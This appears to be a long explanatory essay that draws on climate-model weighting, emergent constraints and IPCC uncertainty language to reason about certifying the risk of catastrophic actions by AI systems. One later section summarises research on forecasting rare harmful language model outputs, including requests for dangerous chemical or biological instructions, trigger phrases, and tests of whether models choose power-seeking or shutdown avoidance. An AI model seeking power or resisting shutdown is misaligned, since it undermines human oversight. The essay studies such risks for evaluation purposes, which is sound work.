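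The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, therefore based its projections of global temperature on three studies that had adjusted the models' projections for how well each model matched past temperatures. It averaged the studies' results and combined that average with the output of an emulator, a simple model that imitates the complex ones, set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, the resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the models.

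RealClimate (2021) points out that the report still used the hot models in its maps of what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C. A model that reaches 2 °C too early may still give a good picture of a world that is 2 °C warmer.

The IPCC published its assessed warming only as a global average, while researchers who study floods or harvests need the models' full output. The Carbon Brief article suggests a simple screen based on the transient climate response, which is the warming at the point when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures but excludes 40% of the models.

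Other researchers objected to this, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. Later evidence supports them on some impacts. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024), in *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity*, found that changes in the climatic drivers of floods, droughts and wildfires in CMIP6 models generally do not correlate with climate sensitivity. Dropping a model because of its sensitivity may therefore discard a realistic projection of drought. The Carbon Brief article accepts part of the objection and recommends using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

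That exception matters most for a certifier. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if climate sensitivity is above 5 °C. The IPCC's 90% range is 2 to 5 °C, which leaves a chance of about 5% above it. Giving every model equal weight would put the chance at 18%, more than three times the IPCC's figure. Keeping only the models with a sensitivity between 2.5 and 4 °C, another screen that Carbon Brief mentions, improves the estimate of average warming but puts the chance of catastrophe at zero.

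### A formula for fit and similarity

Scientists can also keep every model and give some of them less weight. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a scheme that Lukas Brunner and colleagues developed into a method called ClimWIP. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)),

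where the sum runs over all the other models j. Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how large a distance has to be before it matters.

The numerator is larger for models that fit observations better. The denominator is roughly the number of near-identical models, including the model itself. It is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and equals 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the two copies together get the weight of a single model.

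Suppose two identical models assign a probability of 10⁻⁴ to harm from some action, and a third, very different model assigns 10⁻². The table shows the results of applying four rules to these figures. The third row assumes that the third model fits past data ten times worse than the others, meaning its numerator is a tenth of theirs.

| Rule | Weights | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |
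| Duplicates discounted | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Duplicates discounted, fit rewarded | 5/11, 5/11, 1/11 | 10⁻³ |
| Maximum | none | 10⁻² |

Discounting the duplicates raises the average here because the duplicated model is the reassuring one. If the alarming model were duplicated instead, discounting would lower the average from 6.7 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻³. In either case, discounting prevents anyone from changing the result by submitting the same model twice. If every copy had equal weight, 99 copies of the reassuring model would bring the average down to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

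With the same models and data, the average in the third row depends heavily on σ_D. Halving σ_D increases the penalty for poor fit from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10,000 and lowers the average to about 10⁻⁴. Doubling it raises the average to 3.7 × 10⁻³.

Brunner and colleagues chose σ_D with perfect-model tests, in which one climate model stands in for the real world. They weighted the other models by how well they matched the stand-in's past, then checked whether its future fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their predictions. They repeated this with each model as the stand-in and took the smallest σ_D that succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to set a range for temperature, but the test cannot detect an error that all the models share, because the stand-in is itself a climate model. A test with a few dozen models also cannot show whether a weight of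 one in ten thousand is right.

The measure of similarity must also be chosen carefully. At the chemical plant, a model in which the pipe is sound and a model in which it turns brittle in frost give the same output in mild weather. ClimWIP would treat them as duplicates and halve the weight of each. Deleting one of every pair of duplicates to save computing time might remove the only model that includes frost.

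### Scoring the average instead of each model

ClimWIP scores each model on its own. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) call this individual performance weighting in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*. They compare it with ensemble performance weighting, which scores the weighted average of all the models and favours weights that make it fit the observations.

Grusdt and colleagues tested both approaches on two artificial models of surface temperature, each perfect in one hemisphere and wrong by the same amounts in the other. The best average gives each model a weight of one half. They then added copies of the second model. When they scored the models individually, without a penalty for similarity, ten copies reduced the first model's weight to one eleventh. When they scored the average, the first model's weight stayed at about one half, because another copy could not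 improve the fit. They conclude that ensemble weighting makes a separate penalty for duplicates unnecessary.

Ensemble weighting needs a prior over the possible sets of weights. The obvious choice is a flat prior, which treats every set that adds up to one as equally probable, but it can strongly favor results near the plain average of the models before anyone has compared the models with data. Grusdt and colleagues generated values for 38 synthetic models from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. When they drew sets of weights from a flat prior, nearly all the weighted averages were close to the plain average.

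The reason is that most sets of 38 weights are fairly even. The flat prior belongs to a family called Dirichlet distributions, with a parameter α that controls how even the weights tend to be. If N models have values with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of their weighted average under the prior is

s / √(Nα + 1).

The flat prior has α = 1, so with 38 models the weighted average varies about 0.16 times as much as the models do. Grusdt and colleagues recommend α = 1/N instead, which raises this ratio to 0.71.

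The choice also mattered for real models. The researchers weighted 38 CMIP6 models so that their average sensitivity would agree with Sherwood and colleagues' estimate. With α = 1/N, the weighted average moved down towards 3 °C, as that estimate suggests. With the flat prior, it stayed near the unweighted average, and the range of projected warming was extremely narrow and almost the same whether or not the estimate was used. Anyone who looked only at the final range would have thought it was narrow because of the estimate, when it was narrow because of the prior.

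A certifier could make this mistake without noticing, because a flat prior over the weights can look like an admission of ignorance. Suppose 37 world models put the probability of harm at 10⁻⁶ and one puts it at 10⁻². The flat prior then implies a chance of only 0.5³⁷, or about 1 in 137 billion, that the last model deserves more than half the weight, a figure few people would defend if they saw it.

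### Whether skill on ordinary data carries over

Giving more weight to models that fit the available data better makes sense only if those models are also more likely to be right about the quantity being predicted. It is reasonable to expect this for global temperature, because past and future warming both depend on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. But regional rainfall also depends on winds, and Katzenberger and colleagues note that the models' uncertainties about warming and circulation are uncorrelated.

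McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill...*, tested whether weighting models by how well they reproduced past global temperature reduces errors in other projections. Errors in regional temperature shrank across most of the world. The projection of global rainfall also improved, but may have become overconfident. Projections of regional rainfall improved only in some places. A model's skill on temperature is therefore some evidence of its skill on closely related quantities, but is unreliable for more distant ones.

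Even for temperature, weighting can raise or lower the projected warming, depending on the data and the method. Brunner and colleagues' weighting lowered it. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) found more warming than an equally weighted ensemble gives. It weighted 37 CMIP6 models by their fit to global temperatures from 2016 to 2024, and estimated 0.58 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the IPCC's 0.45 °C. Under its formula, a model with twice the error variance of another gets about a twenty-third of the other's weight. That is a severe penalty to base on nine years of data, especially as the last two, 2023 and 2024, were the warmest on record at the time.

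Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious with similar data in *ClimateBench v2.0*. The historical simulations for CMIP6 end in 2014, so the years since then are a fair test because nobody could have adjusted the models to match them. In an idealised experiment with one climate model standing in for reality, adding the temperatures from 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of the warming projected by 2050.

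Watson-Parris and colleagues treat the link between models' scores and their future accuracy as a hypothesis to test, so they do not conclude that the models with the best recent scores will be the most accurate in 2050. Nearly all the information in their experiment came from one number, the amount of warming since 2014, which cannot reliably rank dozens of models. They use it to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming. Their benchmark also includes climates from 6,000, 21,000 and 127,000 years ago, which differ from the present one much more than any recent decade does.

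For a certifier, the corresponding question is whether the same process produces the data and the harm. The plant's clean record is good evidence about corrosion but no evidence about frost. Suppose the model that includes frost predicts the pressure in the pipe slightly less well than the others. Weighting the models by predictive accuracy would then discount the risk it predicts on cold nights because of an unrelated error in predicting pressure.

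Judging models by their fit to ordinary data can even favour one that gets the probability of harm wrong. In the Student t example, the standard normal fitted ordinary readings better than the wider normal, which had the right probability of harm. A model's accuracy on ordinary data is therefore evidence of its accuracy about harm only when someone can explain the connection or has tested it under conditions close to the dangerous ones.

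### Choosing a rule for rare catastrophes

Averaging works for temperature partly because some models are too warm and others too cold, so their errors cancel. Errors in small probabilities largely don't cancel. If the true probability of harm is 10⁻², models that omit the cause of the harm will all underestimate it. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a model can overestimate it by far more than 10⁻⁶ but can't underestimate it by more than that, so low estimates can't offset a large overestimate.

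When one model gives a much higher probability of harm than the others, the average is roughly that probability multiplied by the model's weight. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ and one model gives a probability of 10⁻². The action can pass only if that model's weight is below 10⁻⁴, which with equal weights would require more than 10,000 models. With 38 equally weighted models, the average is at least 1/38 of the maximum, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the action is blocked, as it would be if the maximum were used. Equal weighting, or "model democracy", is thus fairly safe in this case, but it fails if the developers can add as many models with low probabilities of harm as they like.

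Unequal weights are riskier because they can become tiny without anyone intending it. In ClimWIP, a model's weight falls to a ten-thousandth of a perfectly fitting model's once its distance from the observations reaches about three times σ_D. Perfect-model tests cannot check weights nearly that small. A certifier that relies on such a weight to discount an alarming model would be claiming odds of ten thousand to one that the model is wrong about harm, after measuring only its poor fit to other data.

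Excluding a model means giving it a weight of zero. This can be justified when the model is clearly broken, as long as the test for this does not depend on whether the model's answer is welcome. ClimateBench has entry tests of this kind. For example, a model must roughly conserve energy and water, and its climate sensitivity must be between 1 and 7 °C, a range that Watson-Parris and colleagues deliberately made much wider than the IPCC's. Even so, many CMIP6 models fail at least one of the entry tests. A certifier that excluded every model with a known physical fault could lose much of its ensemble, so it should also ask whether the fault affects the prediction of harm.

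Taking the maximum avoids most of these difficulties. In the three-model example, the maximum stays at 10⁻² regardless of σ_D or the number of copies of the reassuring model. As with the committee of Bengio and colleagues, the maximum is an upper bound only if at least one member does not underestimate the harm. We can still use weights to choose which models are plausible enough to include, as Bengio and colleagues do with the posterior.

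Near-duplicates need different treatment when weights determine which models the certifier ignores. Suppose models that predict a certain disaster together hold 1% of the weight, divided equally among 100 slightly different versions, and the certifier ignores any model with less than 0.1%. Each version has only 0.01%, so the certifier ignores them all. It should add up the weights of the versions before applying the cut-off.

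For a rare catastrophe, the best of these rules seems to be to take the maximum over all models that pass basic tests, and to lower it only when there is specific evidence that the most alarming model is wrong about harm. The IPCC had such evidence against the hot models, since past warming and ancient climates both bear directly on climate sensitivity. A certifier often won't, and using the maximum will then block some harmless actions. Knutti's host may put up the tent even when rain is unlikely, if a soaking would do serious damage and the tent is easy to put up. Refusing an action is sometimes just as easy. When it isn't, the operators would do better to test the alarming prediction than to look for weights that make it negligible.

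## Estimating what cannot be observed from what can

An engineer can cool a piece of steel to see whether it turns brittle, but nobody can double the planet's carbon dioxide as a trial run or cause a catastrophe many times to find out how often it happens. Climate scientists partly get around this by finding something observable today that varies across climate models in step with the future quantity they want to predict, and then measuring it in the real world. The relation between the two quantities is called an emergent constraint. A certifier could try the same approach with near misses, which are far more common than catastrophes.

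### A line through the models

Suppose each of M climate models gives a value x for something observable, such as how quickly snow melts in spring, and a value y for something in the future. Researchers plot the models as points and fit a straight line, y = a + bx. They then measure x in the real world and read y off the line.

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the standard algebra for the error. The scatter s of the models around the line is given by

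s² = Σ(yₘ − a − bxₘ)² / (M − 2),

and the variance of a prediction at a given x is

s² × (1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the models' average. The 1 in the bracket stands for the scatter of single models around the line. The other two terms stand for doubt about where the line runs, which grows as x moves away from the models' average. The measurement of x has an error σₓ of its own, which the slope multiplies. With many models and an x near their average, the total variance is therefore about

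s² + b²σₓ².

Better instruments shrink only the second term. The first term depends on the models, and using it to make a prediction assumes that the real world lies about as far from the line as a typical model does.

### Melting snow

The best-known success concerns snow. When land warms, snow melts and uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms the land further. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006) compared this feedback in 17 models and found that the loss of reflectivity per degree of long-term warming differed between them by a factor of three.

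Every year between April and May, warming melts snow and makes the land less reflective, as long-term warming does on a larger scale. Hall and Qu calculated the loss of reflectivity per degree of spring warming in each model. This figure accounted for 92% of the variance between models in the long-term figure, with a slope of nearly one. Nearly 20 years of satellite data gave the observed spring figure. Eleven models had a weaker feedback than the observed range, three had a stronger one, and only three were close.

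This is convincing because the mechanism is the same in both cases. Snow responds to warmth within weeks, whether the warmth comes from the season or from greenhouse gases. The weak point is the measurement, because the satellites recorded reflected light at a single visible wavelength and researchers had to convert this into total reflectivity. Hall and Qu say the resulting errors are nearly impossible to quantify, but the satellites would have to exaggerate the spring change by a factor of two for the models with the weakest feedback to be realistic.

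### Climate sensitivity from small fluctuations

Climate sensitivity is a harder target because it depends on every feedback at once. Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, tried to infer it from the ups and downs of global temperature from year to year. They began with a very simple model of the planet, as a single store of heat:

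C × dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the departure of the temperature from normal, Q is the extra energy coming in, C is the heat capacity, and λ measures how strongly the planet sheds heat as it warms. A planet with a small λ warms a lot when carbon dioxide doubles. It also recovers slowly from random disturbances, so its temperature wanders further and each year resembles the last more closely. The model turns this into an equation:

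sensitivity = √2 × (F/σ_Q) × Ψ, where Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

F is the energy added by doubling carbon dioxide, σ_Q is the typical size of the random disturbances, σ_T is the typical size of the temperature swings, and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next.

Satellite records are too short to measure σ_Q reliably, so Cox and colleagues took the slope of the relation from 16 CMIP5 models. The fitted slope was 12.1, and the theory predicted 12.2. The observed Ψ then gave a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and a less than 1% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 66% range had been 1.5 to 4.5 °C for most of the previous 25 years. Cox said in *Narrowing down long term global warming estimates*, an announcement from Britain's Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, that the study "all but rules-out very low or very high climate sensitivities".

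Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the models. In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, Williamson and Sansom (2019; Daniel Williamson, not Cox's co-author Mark Williamson) refitted the line and found a scatter of 0.59 °C. The observed Ψ is 0.13 with an error of 0.016, and multiplying that error by the slope gives 0.19 °C. Combining this with the scatter gives about 0.62 °C, so a perfect temperature record would narrow the range by only about 5%.

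The theory holds only if the fluctuations are random, but temperatures since 1880 also reflect volcanoes, aerosols and greenhouse gases. Cox and colleagues tried to remove these effects by subtracting a straight-line trend from each 55-year stretch of the record. Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was enough in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* by repeating the analysis with simulations of the preindustrial climate, in which nothing outside the climate system changes. The relation was still there, but the line was different, so the same observed Ψ gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C instead of 1.6 to 4.0 °C.

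Po-Chedley and colleagues also cut the preindustrial simulations into random pieces as long as the real record, 137 years. Only about 7% of the samples showed a correlation as strong as the one Cox and colleagues found. Adding six more models to the historical analysis reduced the share of the variance that Ψ explained from 59% to 42%. They conclude that Ψ partly measures the response to human and volcanic influences. That response may still be related to climate sensitivity, but not for the reason the theory gives. This matters because the theory was the main reason to trust the line beyond the models that produced it.

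### How the constraints fared in later tests

Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 proposed constraints, including this one. They split the correlation between each constraint and climate sensitivity into contributions from separate feedbacks, such as clouds, snow and water vapour. Each contribution is the constraint's correlation with that feedback, multiplied by how much the feedback adds to the spread in sensitivity. They then split the contributions by region. A constraint said to work through low clouds over tropical oceans should get most of its correlation from those clouds.

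Four constraints passed. Six failed, either because the correlation came from the wrong process or because it disappeared in another set of models. Another six had no explanation clear enough to test, and three were ambiguous. One that failed used the difference between summer and winter temperatures, whose correlation with climate sensitivity was −0.36 in CMIP3 and +0.35 in CMIP5. A link to the seasons had worked well for snow, but it did not help with climate sensitivity, which is the sum of many processes.

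Caldwell and colleagues classed the constraint proposed by Cox and colleagues as ambiguous because its explanation doesn't specify a particular feedback or region. The correlation turned out to come mainly from sunlight reflected by clouds, although the theory behind it doesn't involve clouds.

The four credible constraints all implied a fairly high sensitivity. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four concern low clouds in the tropics and three are significantly correlated with one another. Caldwell and colleagues decline to combine them into one estimate until it is clear how they are related.

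The CMIP6 models provided a stricter test, because nobody had used them to find any of these relations. Schlund and colleagues recalculated 11 constraints with the new models. The 66% ranges for climate sensitivity became 51% wider on average, and the best estimates rose by 12%. The share of variance explained by the constraint of Cox and colleagues fell from 31% to 1%. Another constraint, based on errors in simulated humidity, changed sign.

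Some credible constraints did not hold up. Schlund and colleagues retested three of the four that Caldwell and colleagues had accepted. The one based on how low clouds respond to the seasons became much stronger, but the other two weakened. The share of variance explained fell from 38% to 12% for the constraint based on the reflectivity of tropical clouds, and from 28% to 3% for the one based on the mixing of air over tropical oceans. Checking the mechanism was still worthwhile, but it gave less protection than one might have hoped.

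Schlund and colleagues think the most likely reason is that modellers had changed how they represent clouds. More of the new models had a high sensitivity, but the observable quantities had not changed to match, which suggests that new feedbacks were affecting sensitivity. Some of the original relations may also have arisen by chance in a small sample.

Switching from CMIP5 to CMIP6 models changes the tail much more than the best estimate. With CMIP5 models, the recalculated Cox constraint gives a climate sensitivity of 3.03 ± 0.73 °C at 66% confidence, which implies about a 3% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C if the errors are normal. With CMIP6 models and the same observations, it gives 3.71 ± 1.09 °C and a chance of about 24%. The best estimate rose by less than a quarter, while the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C rose about ninefold. A certifier that estimates only the tail would have had to withdraw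 its certificate without any new evidence about the world.

### What the regression leaves out

The error formula treats the real world as one more model drawn from the same collection. Williamson and Sansom argue that this assumption is indefensible in its usual form. Even a weaker form requires that no process missing from all the models would make the real world behave differently. If we know of such a process, or of an error that all the models share, the usual range is too narrow.

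Their remedy is to use a separate line for the real world. Its slope is centred on the slope in the models but can differ from it, and so can the scatter. Researchers choose how much the slope can differ by stating how confident they are, on physical grounds, that the relation holds in reality. The table shows the results for the Cox constraint.

| Confidence that the relation is real | 66% range (°C) | 95% range (°C) |
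|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| 90% | 2.1 to 3.5 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
| 66% | 1.8 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 5.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 4.1 | −0.5 to 6.0 |

A researcher with 90% confidence can keep almost the whole result, which is a fair defence of using the method to estimate a likely range. The upper limits move more. Doubt widens the range but leaves its centre near 2.8 °C. This matters for safety because a symmetrical allowance for doubt describes a missing process badly if that process can only make things worse.

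Williamson and Sansom refuse to apply their method to relations found by searching through model output. They generated random numbers for 43 imaginary models with 10,000 outputs each, and the strongest correlation between two outputs was usually between 0.7 and 0.85. Cox and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77. They had derived their relation from theory before fitting it, so theirs is not a fluke of this kind, but a correlation of that size means little if it is the best of thousands. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (2018), which develops the theory behind Ψ, also warns against indiscriminate searching.

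A theory can also share the models' simplifications. Schlund and colleagues cite work by James Annan and others, who added a deep ocean to the simple model of the planet and found that the straight-line relation between Ψ and climate sensitivity no longer held. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, lists several more ways such relations can fail, including code shared between models, tipping points, and processes that every model lacks. Cox and Hall co-wrote the review, so its list does not come from opponents of the method.

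### Combining three kinds of evidence

The 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues, which drew on physical processes such as clouds, recent warming and ancient climates, put less weight on any single relation. For each possible value S of the climate sensitivity, the researchers estimated how probable each body of evidence would be if S were the true value. These are statistical likelihoods, and Bayes' rule multiplies them:

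P(S | all evidence) is proportional to P(S) × P(processes | S) × P(recent warming | S) × P(ancient climates | S)

The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Scientists have measured recent warming directly, but the record is short and nobody knows exactly how much aerosols have cooled the planet. Ancient climates show the response to large changes, but scientists have to reconstruct both the temperatures and their causes. Strong aerosol cooling could mask a high climate sensitivity in the recent record, but a sensitivity that high would have made the last ice age colder than it seems to have been.

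The combined 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, about half as wide as the IPCC's earlier range. Much of this narrowing depends on treating the three kinds of evidence as independent. Three estimates that each have a standard error of 1 °C have a combined standard error of 0.58 °C if their errors are independent, but 0.82 °C if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The same problem arises when two safety arguments share a flaw.

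Sherwood and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered, for example by starting from a different prior and weakening parts of the evidence. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C in these tests. In a list of limitations quoted in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, they say that the calculation uses one particular prior, assumes independence, and "makes no allowances for 'unknown unknowns'".

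The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report took the same general approach. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes how earlier reports relied mainly on climate models, while this one drew on process understanding, measured warming, ancient climates and emergent constraints. The assessment narrowed the 66% range to 2.5–4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Using emergent constraints as one of four kinds of evidence seems about right after the CMIP6 results.

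Leaving out unknown unknowns has little effect on a 66% range. Suppose the sensitivity has a normal distribution with a mean of 3.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and we then allow a 5% chance that an overlooked problem makes the true standard deviation 1.5 °C. Each end of the 66% range moves by about 0.02 °C, but the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C rises from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 630. Sherwood and colleagues could reasonably leave out unknown unknowns, but a certifier works in the tail of the distribution, where that omission would dominate the answer.

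### From near misses to catastrophes

A certifier could build an emergent constraint out of simulators. Suppose developers have many simulators of an AI agent at work, and in each one they record how often an action leads to a near miss and how often it leads to a catastrophe. They express both rates as powers of ten, so that x is −3 if one action in a thousand leads to a near miss. Across the simulators, the line is

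y = x − 3,

with a scatter of 0.3. In other words, about one near miss in a thousand becomes a catastrophe. The agent's real record shows near misses at a rate of 10⁻³, with an error of 0.1 in the exponent.

The estimated rate of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶. The combined error is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32, so the 97.5% upper limit is 10^(−6 + 1.96 × 0.32), about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the errors are normal on the log scale, the average of the possible rates is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the estimate because the high values raise the average. A certifier that accepts a risk of at most one in a million should use this average or the upper limit, and would refuse the action either way.

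This method needs very little data. If the error of 0.1 comes only from counting, about 19 near misses in 19,000 actions are enough, whereas the rule of three requires three million harmless trials for a bound of one in a million. More near misses would improve the estimate only slightly, because nine-tenths of the variance comes from differences between simulators. Even an infinitely long record would leave the upper limit at 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

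The calculation treats reality as one more simulator. Suppose all the simulators lack a mechanism that causes catastrophes without near misses and, like frost at the chemical plant, operates only in conditions the record does not include. If it adds 10⁻⁴ to the rate in those conditions, the true rate there is about a hundred times the estimate and 24 times the upper limit. The line still fits the simulators perfectly, and near misses still occur at the expected rate.

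If the mechanism had been active during the 19,000 recorded actions and had added 10⁻⁴ to the catastrophe rate, there would have been an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, so a record with no catastrophes is some evidence against a rate that high. But a mechanism that adds 10⁻⁵ would have had an 83% chance of causing none, and it would still put the true rate well above the upper limit. Even if each of its catastrophes also counted as a near miss, the near-miss rate would rise by only 1%, too little to detect in a record with an error of more than 20%.

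The near-miss rate is useful evidence about accidents that begin as near misses. Hall and Qu's snow study is the model to follow, because the same process produces both what they measured and what they predicted. Similarly, counting leaks helps estimate how often pipes will leak and then burst, but not how often they will shatter in frost.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this method since 1979 in its programme on accident precursors. When equipment fails at a reactor, analysts use a risk model of the plant to calculate the probability that, given that failure, the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The programme put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up such probabilities and dividing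 by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often a core will be damaged, even if no core has yet been damaged.

This is better than counting near misses because it gives more weight to an event that left one safeguard standing than to one that left five. But the probability that the remaining safeguards would fail still comes from a model. If a plant has two backup generators and each fails to start once in a hundred times, a model that treats them as independent gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail. A record of single generators failing to start would support that figure, but it wouldn't show how likely a flood is to disable both. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. Nuclear analysts include common causes in their models, but only the ones they have thought of.

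Reactors are also similar enough for one plant's failures to be informative about another's, and they change slowly, whereas developers replace AI systems every few months. The CMIP6 results suggest that a relation between near misses and catastrophes could weaken when a new generation of simulators arrives, and for AI the agent would change as well.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

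Developers can sometimes extrapolate from the AI system's own behaviour instead of relying on other models. A company might test a language model on a thousand questions and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

A language model gives different answers to the same question at different times, so each question has some probability of producing a harmful answer. For many questions this is tiny but above zero, and developers can measure it even if every answer they have seen was harmless. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, p. They found that the highest values of p rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, with

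−log(−log p)

increasing roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the most dangerous question in a hundred typically has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the rule it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst question in 10,000 should therefore have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A danger that looks negligible in testing can become a practical problem when many more questions are asked.

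Jones and colleagues tested this with up to 100,000 generated questions per topic, many of them requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the results from 10,000 to 90,000. In the main test, 72% of forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

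For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A second experiment looked at whether a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. There, the forecasts of the highest p were much closer, with an average error of 0.05. But that experiment used multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers may not reflect what it does in more open situations.

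This is an advance on the climate case because the forecasters could check their predictions, which nobody can do for climate sensitivity or for a catastrophe. The checks also show how wide the margin has to be. If a forecast of one in a million can easily be too low by a factor of 50, the true probability may be one in 20,000.

The checks vary only the number of questions, increasing it by a factor of at most a thousand. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of questions but have not tested that. They also assume that the questions after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose one question in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model give a harmful answer almost every time. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including no such question, in which case the ten highest values of p would not reveal that one exists.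 About ten such questions would appear among 100,000 questions after release.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that developers can update the forecast as new kinds of questions arrive. This would probably catch the unusual phrase after the first few cases, which is too late if one of them is a catastrophe.

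## Likelihood scales and levels of confidence

A forecast of one in a million that could be too low by a factor of 50 should be reported differently from one based on long experience. Climate scientists make this distinction with two scales, one for how probable an outcome is and another for how well the evidence supports the finding. A certifier could similarly state with each bound how far to trust it.

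### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven phrases that stand for ranges of probability. The IPCC calls them likelihood terms, but they describe the probability of outcomes, not the statistical likelihood of a theory.

| IPCC likelihood | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
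| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". Their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors who know enough to give a probability range or a full distribution should give that instead of a phrase.

IPCC confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then grade the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement justify more confidence, but there is no formula for combining the two grades into a level. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how the Third Assessment Report of 2001 tied confidence levels to probabilities,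 such as 33–67% for "medium". Under the 2010 note, a confidence level is not a probability.

Authors should give the probability of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in that probability, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. If their grounds are weaker, they should state the confidence alone, or just describe the evidence and the agreement. Each key finding also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty and that groups become overconfident in a shared view. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion.

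This rule would help a certifier. At the chemical plant, the certifier could not report a burst probability of 1.5 in ten million for a freezing night unless somebody had high confidence that its two theories covered freezing weather. But the IPCC's likelihood phrases are far too coarse. "Exceptionally unlikely" would describe both a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe from an action and a one in a million chance. The IPCC could easily add a phrase for one in a million, but authors would seldom have enough confidence to use it.

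The IPCC's public documents show no change to the guidance for the Seventh Assessment Report. The Sixth also used the 2010 note, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the history of the IPCC's language. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop in February that the IPCC has not endorsed, still refers to the note. Experts reviewed the first draft of the volume on physical science between August and October (IPCC, 2026). Governments had still not agreed on a publication timetable by late October, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), so the IPCC has time to revise the guidance.

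### How readers and authors interpret the scales

David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to estimate the probabilities conveyed by sentences from IPCC reports. The answers, published in 2014, were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each likelihood phrase reduced the error.

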